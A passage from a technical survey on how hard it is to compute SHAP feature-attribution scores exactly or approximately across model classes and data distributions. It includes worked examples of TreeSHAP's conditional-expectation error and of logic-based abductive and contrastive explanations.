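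$$p_j' = \frac{p_j + z}{1 + z}.$$

If $\mathbb{E}_z[G]$ is the expected output under the new probabilities, then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k\,H_k(G) = (1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[G].$$

We can see why by drawing an input in two stages. First, each feature joins a coalition independently with probability $z/(1+z)$. Then we set the features in the coalition to 1 and draw the rest from the original distribution. Feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $z/(1+z) + p_j/(1+z)$, which is $p_j'$. Coalition $S$ occurs with probability $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$, and the expected output given $S$ is $v(S)$. Averaging over all coalitions and multiplying by $(1+z)^n$ gives the identity.

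The left side is a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are the unknown sums $H_0, \dots, H_n$. Each value of $z$ gives one linear equation in these sums. The equations from $n+1$ different values have exactly one solution, because $n+1$ points determine a polynomial of degree $n$.

For $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ at (1,1) with fair bits, the coalition values from the first section give $H_0 = 1/4$, $H_1 = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ and $H_2 = 1$, so the left side is $1/4 + z + z^2$. On the right, both features are 1 with probability $\left(\frac{1/2+z}{1+z}\right)^2$. Multiplying by $(1+z)^2$ leaves $(1/2+z)^2$, which is also $1/4 + z + z^2$. Someone who could only query expected outputs would find 9/4, 25/4 and 49/4 for the right side at $z$ = 1, 2 and 3. The equations are then

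$$H_0 + H_1 + H_2 = \tfrac94,\qquad H_0 + 2H_1 + 4H_2 = \tfrac{25}{4},\qquad H_0 + 3H_1 + 9H_2 = \tfrac{49}{4},$$

and their solution is 1/4, 1 and 1.

To score a feature, we apply this method to the same two copies of the model as in the circuit algorithm, so we need to compute $2n$ expected outputs. Solving the equations takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. The theorem also covers real-valued outputs and features with more than two values. For such features, we only need to record whether the value is the same as in the instance.

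Mohammadi and colleagues point out that solving systems of equations of this type can greatly amplify rounding errors. Computing with exact fractions avoids these errors but is slower.

### Sorting the models

With this theorem, we can sort models by how hard it is to average their output over independent features. The table shows the main cases from Van den Broeck and colleagues.

| Model | Computing the expected output | Exact SHAP scores |
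|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Insert the mean of each feature | Polynomial time |
| Linear regression with added products of feature pairs | Insert the means in every term | Polynomial time |
| Decision or regression tree | Weight each leaf's value by the probability of reaching the leaf | Polynomial time |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuit | Add at OR gates, multiply at AND gates | Polynomial time |
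| Logistic regression that outputs a probability | At least as hard as counting equal splits of a list of numbers | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes classifier that outputs a probability | Equivalent to logistic regression | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Includes logistic regression as a special case | #P-hard |
| General logical formula | Count the satisfying assignments | #P-hard |

Tree ensembles can be on either side, depending on how they combine their trees, as the next section explains.

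Neither decomposability nor determinism alone is enough to make exact SHAP scores easy to compute for circuits. Arenas and colleagues prove this with De Morgan's laws, by which "$A$ AND $B$" is the same as "NOT (NOT $A$ OR NOT $B$)". Rewriting every AND gate this way turns any circuit into an equivalent one with no AND gates, which is trivially decomposable. A fast algorithm for all decomposable circuits would therefore work for all circuits, and could be used to count their satisfying assignments. The same argument works for determinism if the OR gates are removed instead.

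These hardness results concern whole classes of models, and SHAP scores can still be easy to compute for individual models in a class. The paper classifier from the previous section is a general logical formula, but its scores are easy to compute because it can be written as a small deterministic and decomposable circuit.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, computes a weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot x$, and turns it into a probability with the S-shaped function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Van den Broeck and colleagues nevertheless proved that computing its expected output is #P-hard, even under the uniform distribution. Their proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

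The connection is easiest to see when the weights are large, because $\sigma$ is then almost a step function and the expected output is close to the fraction of inputs whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose each of three features indicates whether one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 belongs to the first group. Of the eight possible groups, five have a sum above 2.5 and three have a sum above 3.5, so two groups, {3} and {1, 2}, add up to exactly 3, which is half the total. We can therefore count the equal splits from two expected outputs, provided that the weights are large enough to make the step sharp.

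The hard cases require weights with many digits. If all the weights are small integers, the weighted sum can take only a few values. A program can then compute the probability of each value by adding one feature at a time, and use those probabilities to compute the expected output.

This hardness extends to networks of sigmoid units, since a single unit is a logistic regression. Baseline SHAP involves no averaging over inputs, but Marzouk and colleagues proved that its scores still can't be computed in polynomial time for sigmoid networks, under the standard assumption that P ≠ co-NP. Their proof uses weighted voting, in which a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota. Deciding whether a given voter ever changes the outcome is known to be hard, and a sigmoid network can approximate the voting rule closely enough that a baseline score gives the answer.

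This result is consistent with the theorem. Baseline SHAP corresponds to a distribution that puts all its probability on the reference input, so computing the expected output takes a single evaluation of the model. But the equations for $H_k$ also require expected outputs under other product distributions, in which every feature has some chance of taking its actual value, and those expected outputs are hard to compute.

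### Formulas in disjunctive normal form

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of features or negated features. Written this way, the paper classifier is

$$\text{(fg AND dtr) OR (fg AND nf AND na)}.$$

DNF formulas are decomposable but generally not deterministic, since an input can satisfy several terms at once. Counting their satisfying assignments is #P-hard, so computing their SHAP scores is also #P-hard.

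The satisfying assignments of a DNF formula are much easier to count approximately than exactly. In 1989, Karp, Luby and Madras found a fast randomized algorithm that estimates their number to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues proved that no similar algorithm exists for SHAP scores unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Researchers widely doubt this. The result holds under the uniform distribution and rules out even an estimate that may be off by 99% of the true score.

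Even estimating SHAP scores to within a bounded percentage error is hard for DNF formulas. Given a DNF formula $\varphi$, we can add a new feature $y$ and consider its score in the classifier $\varphi \text{ OR } y$ at an instance with $y = 1$. Fixing $y$ at 1 guarantees acceptance, so $y$ contributes nothing to a coalition only if the classifier already accepts every input that agrees with the instance on that coalition. The score of $y$ is therefore zero if $\varphi$ accepts every input and positive otherwise. An estimate with a bounded percentage error is zero exactly when the true score is zero, so computing one would also decide whether $\varphi$ accepts every input, which is a hard problem.

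That problem is trivial for formulas without negations, because they reject the input in which every feature is 0. Arenas and colleagues showed that approximating the scores is still hard for these formulas, even if every term has at most two features. Their proof encodes a network as a formula with one feature per node. The formula rejects exactly the sets of nodes that form a clique, meaning that every two nodes in the set are linked. The score of an added feature $y$ then depends on the number and size of the cliques. Even a rough estimate of this score would distinguish networks with a large clique from networks whose cliques are at most a third of that size, and making this distinction is NP-hard.

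Ranking features by their SHAP scores is also hard in general, even if the scores themselves aren't needed. For formulas without negations and with at most three features per term, Arenas and colleagues proved that no fast randomized algorithm can decide which of two features has the higher score, again unless NP = RP.

These results are consistent with the guarantee for the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which brings estimates to within 0.01 of the true score for any classifier. That guarantee limits absolute error, while the hardness result concerns error relative to the score, which can be tiny. Suppose that $\varphi$ has 20 features and rejects a single input, which differs from the instance in every feature. Then $y$ contributes only to the empty coalition, and its score is $2^{-21}/21$, or about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Users could not distinguish this score from zero with any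 realistic number of samples, but few would need to. The ranking result matters more in practice, because sampling cannot reliably order two features whose scores differ by less than the sampling error.

### Neural networks with few neurons per layer

Binary neural networks, such as those Bertossi and León converted into circuits, restrict weights and outputs to two values. This removes the long numbers that make exact SHAP scores hard to compute for a single sigmoid unit, but the scores can still be hard to compute for a whole network. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues examined which properties of binary networks cause this difficulty.

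Computing SHAP scores exactly is hard even for neural networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can represent any logical formula that is an AND of several conditions, each an OR of features or negated features. Each hidden neuron checks one condition, and the output neuron checks that all of them hold. The number of assignments that satisfy the formula could then be computed from the network's SHAP scores, and counting those assignments is known to be hard.

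Such a network needs as many hidden neurons as the formula has conditions, so it can be very wide. If the width is limited, exact scores take polynomial time for any number of layers. Marzouk and colleagues convert the network, layer by layer, into a tensor train, the chain of small arrays mentioned in the previous section. The conversion time is proportional to

$$R^W$$

times a polynomial in the number of layers and the size of the input. Here $W$ is the width, and $R$ is the largest number of inputs that must match the signs of their weights for a neuron to output 1. With $R = 5$, the factor is 3,125 for five neurons per layer and about $10^{14}$ for 20. The method therefore suits deep, narrow networks, whereas most networks in use are wide.

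The computation for tensor trains can also be split among many processors. With enough of them, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. The same applies to decision trees and linear models, which can be converted into tensor trains. However, tensor networks without the chain structure can represent any logical formula compactly, and computing their SHAP scores is #P-hard.

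The experiment by Bertossi and León also shows how conversion can require a lot of computation. The guaranteed limit on the time needed to turn a formula into a circuit depends on the formula's *treewidth*, which is low if the features interact in a tree-like pattern. Their formula had 2,391 conditions and a treewidth of 12, the highest possible for 13 features. The resulting circuit had more than twice as many gates as there are possible inputs, so the experiment offers little evidence that circuits would remain manageable for networks with many more features.

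### Provable bounds for ordinary networks

An algorithm can still avoid listing all coalitions in favourable cases when a network's weights are unrestricted. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits. Its algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound for each score and narrows the gap until the bounds meet or the user stops it.

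The algorithm divides the coalitions into groups. In each group, some features are always in the coalition, some are always out, and the rest are undecided. By passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values, the algorithm bounds the marginal contribution of feature $i$ for all coalitions in a group at once. It then multiplies these bounds by the group's total Shapley weight. If $s$ features are decided and $r$ of them are in, this weight is

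$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Adding up the results over all groups gives bounds on the score. To tighten them, the algorithm picks a group with loose bounds and splits it into two groups, one that includes an undecided feature and one that excludes it. A group whose lower and upper bounds are equal needs no further splitting.

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is the same for every coalition, so the bounds meet at the first step. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within separate regions of its input space, and the algorithm is fast if a few splits confine each group of coalitions to one region. In the worst case, it must split down to single coalitions, which takes exponential time.

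Boetius and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on standard data sets, using the interventional value function with 100 background examples. The SHAP library's enumeration method was faster on problems with up to about $2^{20}$ coalitions but ran out of memory on larger ones. The new method computed exact scores for up to 25 features, with a median time of 316 seconds per explanation at 25 features.

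With 60 features, the method took 13 seconds to bound every score to within 10% of the network's output, but it did not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. Bounds as wide as 10% can fail to show whether a small score is positive or negative. On three data sets with fewer than 60 features, the method found no tight bounds, so the number of features alone does not predict whether it will work.

Boetius and colleagues had their most striking success on images of handwritten digits. They divided an image into 64 squares, treated each as one feature and computed exact baseline scores in 34 seconds, although there are $2^{64}$ coalitions. They attribute the speed to the network's output being constant across many coalitions. The all-black reference image probably contributed, because the digits are white on black and replacing a background square with its reference value changes nothing.

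Exact scores also let researchers test estimators on networks that were previously too large. In one such comparison, LeverageSHAP, a newer method, had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP. Another estimator, TreeMSR, performed unevenly across data sets, which earlier tests on tree models had not revealed.

### Models whose output is a product

The integral behind QuadraSHAP, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, is easy to write down when a coalition's value is a product with one factor per feature. Let $u_j$ be the factor of feature $j$ when it is in the coalition and $\tilde u_j$ its factor otherwise. The score of feature $i$ is then

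$$\phi_i = (u_i - \tilde u_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\bigl[(1-t)\,\tilde u_j + t\,u_j\bigr]\,dt.$$

The bracket is the expected factor of feature $j$ if it joins the coalition with probability $t$. In the AND example, each factor is 1 if the feature is in the coalition and 1/2 if it is not, so the bracket is $(1+t)/2$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 3/4, and multiplying by $1 - 1/2$ gives 3/8, as before.

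Computing the exact score requires evaluating the integrand at $n/2$ points (rounded up), but fewer are often enough for a very accurate result. Before it starts, QuadraSHAP uses the factors to compute a bound on the error, then uses that bound to choose the number of points for a given tolerance.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on Cox models, which estimate how patients' characteristics affect their risk of dying at a given time. The model's relative risk is a product of exponential factors, one per feature. The table shows the average computation time per patient on a graphics processor, with 30 other patients as background data.

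| Data set | Features | Points for the exact score | Time | Points for an error below $10^{-6}$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 54,675 | 27,338 | 4.81 s | 48–57 | 0.06 s |
| DNA methylation in brain tumours | 396,065 | 198,033 | 311 s | 41–53 | 0.36 s |

The largest difference from the exact setting was below $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in both data sets. The tolerance applies only to the integration, not to rounding errors or the error from using 30 patients to represent a whole population.

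For logistic regression, the difficulty of computing SHAP scores depends on which output they explain. The weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is the logarithm of the odds, and its scores follow from the simple formula for linear models. The odds are $e^{w \cdot x}$, a product of one factor per feature, so QuadraSHAP applies. With 1,000 features, the exact score requires 500 points, but a median of 43 was enough for an error below $10^{-6}$. Only the scores for the probability are #P-hard to compute. A user can get exact scores by choosing the odds or their logarithm instead, but these scores divide up a different quantity, and there is no general way to convert them into scores for the probability.

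## How does the assumed data distribution change the difficulty?

Most of the results so far assume independent features, for which conditional and interventional SHAP give the same scores. In real data, features such as age, income and work experience depend on one another, and the two variants differ in both value and difficulty. Interventional scores remain easy to compute for decision trees and several other models, while conditional scores become hard to compute even for a model that just outputs one of its inputs unchanged.

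### A classifier that copies one feature

The *naive Bayes* distribution is one of the simplest models of dependent features. One feature $x_0$, such as whether a patient has a disease, affects the probabilities of all the others, such as symptoms. Once $x_0$ is known, the other features are independent of each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that simply outputs $x_0$, deciding whether the conditional SHAP score of $x_0$ exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

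The average output is easy to compute here because it is the probability of the disease, and Bayes' rule gives the value of any single coalition. Only the average over all coalitions is hard to compute, so the theorem from the previous section fails without independence.

The proof again uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let the numbers be $k_1, \dots, k_n$, with total $2c$, and let every feature be 1 in the instance. Van den Broeck and colleagues choose the probabilities so that symptom $i$ multiplies the odds of the disease by $e^{\lambda k_i}$, starting from odds of $e^{-\lambda(c + 1/2)}$. A coalition $S$ of symptoms then has the value

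$$v(S) = \sigma\Bigl(\lambda\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} k_i - c - \tfrac12\Bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. For large $\lambda$, this is close to 1 if the numbers in $S$ add up to more than $c$, and close to 0 otherwise.

When $x_0$ joins a coalition $S$ of symptoms, the value rises to 1, so $x_0$ contributes $1 - v(S)$. We pair each coalition with the coalition of all the other symptoms, which has the same Shapley weight. If the two coalitions have different sums, $v$ is near 1 for one and near 0 for the other, so the average contribution is about 1/2. If the sums are equal, $v$ is near 0 for both, and the average contribution is about 1. The score of $x_0$ is therefore close to 1/2 if no equal split exists, and measurably higher if one does. For the numbers 1, 1 and 4, it approaches 1/2. For 1, 2 and 3, which split into {3} and {1, 2}, it approaches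 7/12.

Interventional SHAP avoids this difficulty because the classifier is a linear model with a single non-zero weight, and the formula for linear models gives the interventional scores even if the features are dependent. The score of $x_0$ is 1 minus the probability of the disease, and the score of every symptom is zero.

Choosing a simpler model does not make the conditional scores easier to compute. The hardness result applies to every class of models that includes a function of $x_0$ alone, so it covers linear regression, decision trees and neural networks. It also applies to families of distributions that include naive Bayes, such as Bayesian networks.

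### The data set as the distribution

A user who has no model of the distribution can use the *empirical distribution*, which gives every row of a data set the same probability and every other input probability zero. The conditional value of a coalition is then the average output over the rows that agree with the instance on the coalition's features. Computing it takes one pass through the data.

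Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the scores is nevertheless #P-hard, again even if the model outputs a single feature. Computing each coalition's average requires dividing by the number of matching rows, which varies between coalitions. To add up the averages, their method counts how many coalitions of each size match exactly one row, two rows, and so on.

They connect this to counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with a variable $U_i$ for each row and a variable $V_j$ for each feature. The formula contains the condition "$U_i$ or $V_j$" wherever row $i$ differs from the instance on feature $j$. If "false" means "selected", this condition forbids selecting both the row and the feature, so the satisfying assignments are the selections in which every selected row agrees with the instance on every selected feature. For the instance (1,1) and a data set with rows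 (1,1) and (1,0), the only condition is "$U_2$ or $V_2$", and 12 of the 16 assignments satisfy it. Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-hard.

The conditional distribution is usually unknown too, so users have to estimate it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes doing this with models pretrained on tabular data.

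### TreeSHAP and its error

TreeSHAP is the SHAP library's algorithm for decision trees and tree ensembles. An early description, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), defines the value of a coalition as a conditional expectation. The journal article *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports "the first polynomial time algorithm to compute optimal explanations based on game theory". Its preprint, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), gives the details.

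To find the value of a coalition, TreeSHAP starts at the root of the tree. When a node tests a feature in the coalition, TreeSHAP follows the branch that the instance takes. When the feature is outside the coalition, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training rows that went down that branch.

Applying this rule to each coalition separately would take exponential time. The fast version of TreeSHAP uses the fact that the weight of a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path from the root. It keeps track of these products by coalition size, much as the circuit algorithm does. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a maximum depth of $D$, the running time is

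$$O(T L D^2).$$

For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and depth 6, this is on the order of 230,000 steps.

Lundberg and colleagues compared the fast version with the slow one on thousands of random models and data sets with fewer than 15 features. The comparison confirmed that the two versions agree, but it did not show that the rule they share gives the conditional expectation.

TreeSHAP can compute conditional expectations incorrectly, as Van den Broeck and colleagues show with a data set of six rows: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree tests $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. Suppose the coalition contains only $x_2$, with value 0. Three rows have $x_2 = 0$, and two of them have $x_1 = 0$, so the correct weights for the outputs at (0,0) and (1,0) are 2/3 and 1/3. TreeSHAP uses 1/2 and 1/2, because three of the six rows go down each branch at the root. The weights at the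 root should depend on the value of $x_2$, but TreeSHAP uses that value only further down the tree.

We can extend this example to full scores. Let the tree compute $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, and let the instance be (1,1).

| | Conditional | Interventional | TreeSHAP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty coalition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of $x_1$ alone | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of $x_2$ alone | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
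| Value of both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

TreeSHAP's rule gives the conditional value for $x_1$, which the tree tests first, and the interventional value for $x_2$. Its scores are exact Shapley values, but of a third game that depends on the structure of the tree. The two features play the same role in the data and the classifier, yet their scores differ, and would be swapped if the tree tested $x_2$ first. Checking that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average would not reveal the problem, since the total is 2/3 in every column.

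The error had come to light in a GitHub discussion, *TreeSHAP is not exact*, whose opening post reports a similar experiment with a symmetric data set and a symmetric model. Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two trees that compute the same function but receive different feature rankings under TreeSHAP's original rule. Lundberg and colleagues had criticised an older heuristic, the Saabas method, because its scores depend on how close to the root a tree tests a feature. TreeSHAP averages over all orders in which features can be added, which removes this bias if the features are exactly independent in the training data. If they are dependent, a feature's position in the tree can still affect its score.

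No change to TreeSHAP could make it compute exact conditional SHAP scores in polynomial time for every distribution given by a tree, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. TreeSHAP takes its distribution from a tree, and a tree can represent any empirical distribution. Such a tree tests all the features in order and ends a branch as soon as no row of the data set matches it, so it is at most about twice the size of the data set. A polynomial-time exact algorithm for distributions given by trees would therefore also work for all empirical distributions, for which computing the scores is #P-hard.

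### What interventional TreeSHAP computes

Lundberg and colleagues also describe a version for interventional scores, called Independent Tree SHAP. It computes the exact baseline scores with each background row in turn as the reference input, then averages them for each feature. Each average is the exact interventional score for the background data, because the interventional value of a coalition is the average of its baseline values.

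For one reference input, each leaf can be handled separately. An input that mixes the instance and the reference reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path. Some features pass their tests only with the instance's value and must be in the coalition. Others pass only with the reference's value and must be outside it. If a feature passes with neither value, no mixture reaches the leaf, and if it passes with both, it has no effect. Let $U$ be the number of features that must be in the coalition and $V$ the number that must be either in or out. A leaf with output $a$ then contributes

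$$a\,\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!} \qquad\text{or}\qquad -a\,\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}$$

to the score of a feature that must be in or out, respectively. The first fraction is the probability that, in a random order of joining, the feature comes after all the others that must be in and before all those that must be out.

In the six-row example, the reference (0,0) gives each feature a score of 1/2. With (0,1), $x_1$ gets the whole score of 1, and with (1,0), $x_2$ does. The reference (1,1) gives zero to both. Averaging over the six rows gives 1/3 for each feature, as in the table.

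The running time is $O(TRL)$, where $R$ is the number of background rows. The method does not require the features to be independent, because interventional SHAP breaks the dependence by definition. In the GitHub discussion, one of TreeSHAP's developers defended this choice with an argument from causal inference, discussed in a later section.

### The SHAP library and faster algorithms

SHAP's tree explainer offers both methods. The "tree_path_dependent" setting uses the original rule with the training counts stored in the tree, and "interventional" uses background data, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto", which selects the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. A user who supplies no background data therefore gets scores that, for dependent features, are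 generally neither the conditional nor the interventional ones. The documentation still describes Tree SHAP as a "fast and exact method to estimate SHAP values", under several possible assumptions about dependence.

Later algorithms are faster. In 2022, Yu and colleagues published Linear TreeShap, which reduces the time per tree from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$. Mohammadi and colleagues found Linear TreeShap four to twenty times faster than TreeSHAP on five text-classification data sets, with trees up to 100 levels deep. Faster algorithms can be less accurate. According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), an earlier version of Linear TreeShap with the same running time is less numerically stable. A newer algorithm, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), removes the dependence on depth, and the shapiq library uses it for path-dependent scores.

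Computing interventional scores takes time mainly because every prediction is compared with every background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes an earlier method, PLTreeShap, that processes the tree and the background data in advance. It explains $n$ predictions with $m$ background rows in time proportional to $m + n$ instead of $mn$. With 10,000 predictions and 1,000 rows, this factor falls from 10 million to 11,000. Faster path-dependent algorithms compute the same scores as slower ones, so they do not correct the error described above.

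### Results by model, distribution and variant

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, by Marzouk and colleagues, compares the three variants across models and distributions. One of the distributions is the *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state can change from one feature to the next and determines the probabilities of each feature's values. This class includes the simpler distributions discussed so far. A hidden state that never changes gives the empirical distribution if it records which row of a data set was drawn, and naive Bayes if it records whether the patient has the disease.

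The table gives their results for scores of individual predictions. Baseline SHAP has only one row because it uses a reference input instead of a distribution.

| Variant and distribution | Decision trees, ensembles that add scores, linear regression | Ensembles that take a majority vote | Sigmoid networks | Recurrent ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial | NP-hard | Not polynomial unless P = co-NP | co-NP-hard |
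| Interventional, independent features | Polynomial | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Interventional, empirical | Polynomial | NP-hard | Not polynomial unless P = co-NP | co-NP-hard |
| Interventional, hidden Markov | Polynomial | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Conditional, independent features | Polynomial | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Conditional, empirical | NP-hard | NP-hard | – | – |
| Conditional, hidden Markov | #P-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

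Van den Broeck and colleagues prove a stronger result than the one in the table row for conditional SHAP under the empirical distribution. They show that computing these scores is #P-hard for decision trees, linear regression and sigmoid networks.

When the features are dependent, the choice of variant determines whether the problem is easy or hard for the models in the first column. The polynomial-time algorithm converts each model into a *weighted automaton*, which reads the features one at a time and multiplies a vector by a matrix that depends on the feature's value. A hidden Markov model computes the probability of an input in the same way. An interventional score is a sum, over all background inputs and all coalitions, of the background input's probability times the model's output on the mixed input. Both factors are products of matrices, with one matrix per feature, so the algorithm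 can compute the sum feature by feature. At each step, it sums over the feature's possible background values and over whether the feature is in the coalition, while keeping count of the coalition's size.

Computing a conditional value also requires dividing by the probability that a random input agrees with the instance on the coalition. If the features are independent, this probability is a product with one factor per feature, so the same method still works. In a hidden Markov model, the probability generally does not factor this way, and each coalition has its own divisor. The same kind of division makes the naive Bayes and data-set examples hard.

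Interventional TreeSHAP covers only empirical distributions, so the result for hidden Markov models makes exact tree scores feasible for many more distributions. It also holds for *global* scores, which average each feature's score over all inputs. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, by Marzouk and colleagues, covers any distribution that a tensor train can represent, including hidden Markov models and Born machines, which are modelled on quantum physics. Interventional scores for trees, regression ensembles and linear models remain easy to compute under all of these distributions.

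### Adding scores and counting votes

The table has separate columns for two kinds of tree ensemble. A boosted model such as XGBoost adds up the numbers its trees output. By the additivity axiom, computing its scores takes only as long as computing the scores for each tree separately. The same applies to a random forest that averages the probabilities from its trees.

If each tree instead votes for a class and the ensemble outputs the winner, additivity no longer helps, because the winner is not a sum of the votes. Marzouk and colleagues prove that even baseline scores are then NP-hard to compute. Their proof takes a logical formula $\Psi$, an AND of $m$ conditions that each involve at most three features, and adds an extra feature $y$. For each condition, they build a small tree that votes to accept if the condition holds and $y = 1$. They then add $m - 1$ trees that always vote to reject.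 A majority of the $2m - 1$ trees is $m$, so the ensemble accepts only if all of the first $m$ trees do, which means it computes $y \text{ AND } \Psi$.

Let every feature be 1 in the instance and 0 in the reference input. Each coalition of the original features then corresponds to the assignment in which only its features are 1. When $y$ joins the coalition, the output changes from 0 to 1 if that assignment satisfies $\Psi$ and stays at 0 otherwise. The score of $y$ is therefore positive exactly when $\Psi$ has a satisfying assignment, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

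For example, let $\Psi$ have the two conditions "$a$ or $b$" and "not $a$ or not $b$". The ensemble consists of two small trees and one that always rejects. The two assignments that satisfy both conditions set exactly one of $a$ and $b$ to 1. Each corresponds to a single-feature coalition with Shapley weight 1/6, so $y$ scores 1/3. If the ensemble instead outputs the share of trees that accept, each small tree contributes 2/9 to the score of $y$, for a total of 4/9. This calculation doesn't require checking whether both conditions can hold at once.

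Users can often avoid the hard case by explaining the score that determines the decision instead of the decision. For scikit-learn's random forest classifier, the SHAP library explains the class probabilities. For a binary XGBoost classifier, it explains the log-odds by default, which are a sum over trees.

The library can also explain the probability that an XGBoost classifier assigns to a class, if the user chooses the interventional method. Exact scores for this probability are #P-hard to compute in general, because they are already #P-hard for logistic regression, the special case in which each tree tests a single feature. The method of Lundberg and colleagues therefore approximates the step from the sum of the trees' outputs to the probability.

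## By what standard can an exact score be called misleading?

When researchers had only estimates, they could blame an odd SHAP score on sampling error. The polynomial-time algorithm for circuits gave them exact scores for comparison. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, first used such scores to check the SHAP library. They report that the library's scores essentially never matched the exact ones, and that the two almost never even ranked the features in the same order.

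As a second check on which features mattered, Huang and Marques-Silva listed all the logical explanations (defined below) of each prediction. The exact scores disagreed with these too. Some features that appeared in no explanation had non-zero scores, and some that did appear in one scored zero. Since estimation error could not account for this, they concluded that the scores themselves are flawed. That conclusion depends on their standard for which features matter, because a correctly computed Shapley value can be wrong only as an answer to a question beyond its own definition.

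### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A set of features $X$ is *sufficient* for a prediction if every input that agrees with the instance on those features gets the same prediction:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_X = x_X.$$

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its features. It gives the rule that if these features have these values, the prediction is $f(x)$. One prediction can have several abductive explanations, possibly of different sizes.

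We can find a minimal sufficient set by starting with all the features and going through them once, dropping each feature whose removal leaves the set sufficient. A single pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Each test is easy for deterministic and decomposable circuits. If the classifier accepts the instance and every input has nonzero probability, a set is sufficient exactly when its coalition value is 1.

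A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features whose values we can change to get a different prediction while all other features stay the same. Again, changing only some of the features in the set would not be enough.

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate both with the classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ AND } x_3)$. Its output equals $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. The instance (1,1,1) has two abductive explanations, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The second omits $x_1$ because its value doesn't matter when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. The contrastive explanations are $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$.

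Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. If a set shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, we could change the prediction without changing any feature in the set, so the set would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, changing some features outside it alters the prediction, and those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set. The abductive explanations are therefore the *minimal hitting sets* of the contrastive ones: each contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and removing any feature would break this property. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality in 2020, and it goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

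A feature is *relevant* if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the instance, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Because of the duality, the relevant features are also the ones that occur in at least one contrastive explanation. Each feature in a minimal hitting set must be the only member of that set that hits some contrastive explanation, since otherwise we could drop it.

At (1,0,1), the switch selects $x_2$ and the output is 0. The only abductive explanation is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant here, although it was relevant at (1,1,1). But the exact SHAP score of $x_3$ under the uniform distribution is 1/8.

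The term "abductive" comes from logic-based abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation, though the definition doesn't depend on the name. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) mention a controversy over whether these explanations are a case of logic-based abduction, and defend the connection.

### Minimal adversarial examples

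An *adversarial example* is an input that is close to the instance but gets a different prediction. If closeness means changing few features, adversarial examples are directly linked to relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal change that alters the prediction.

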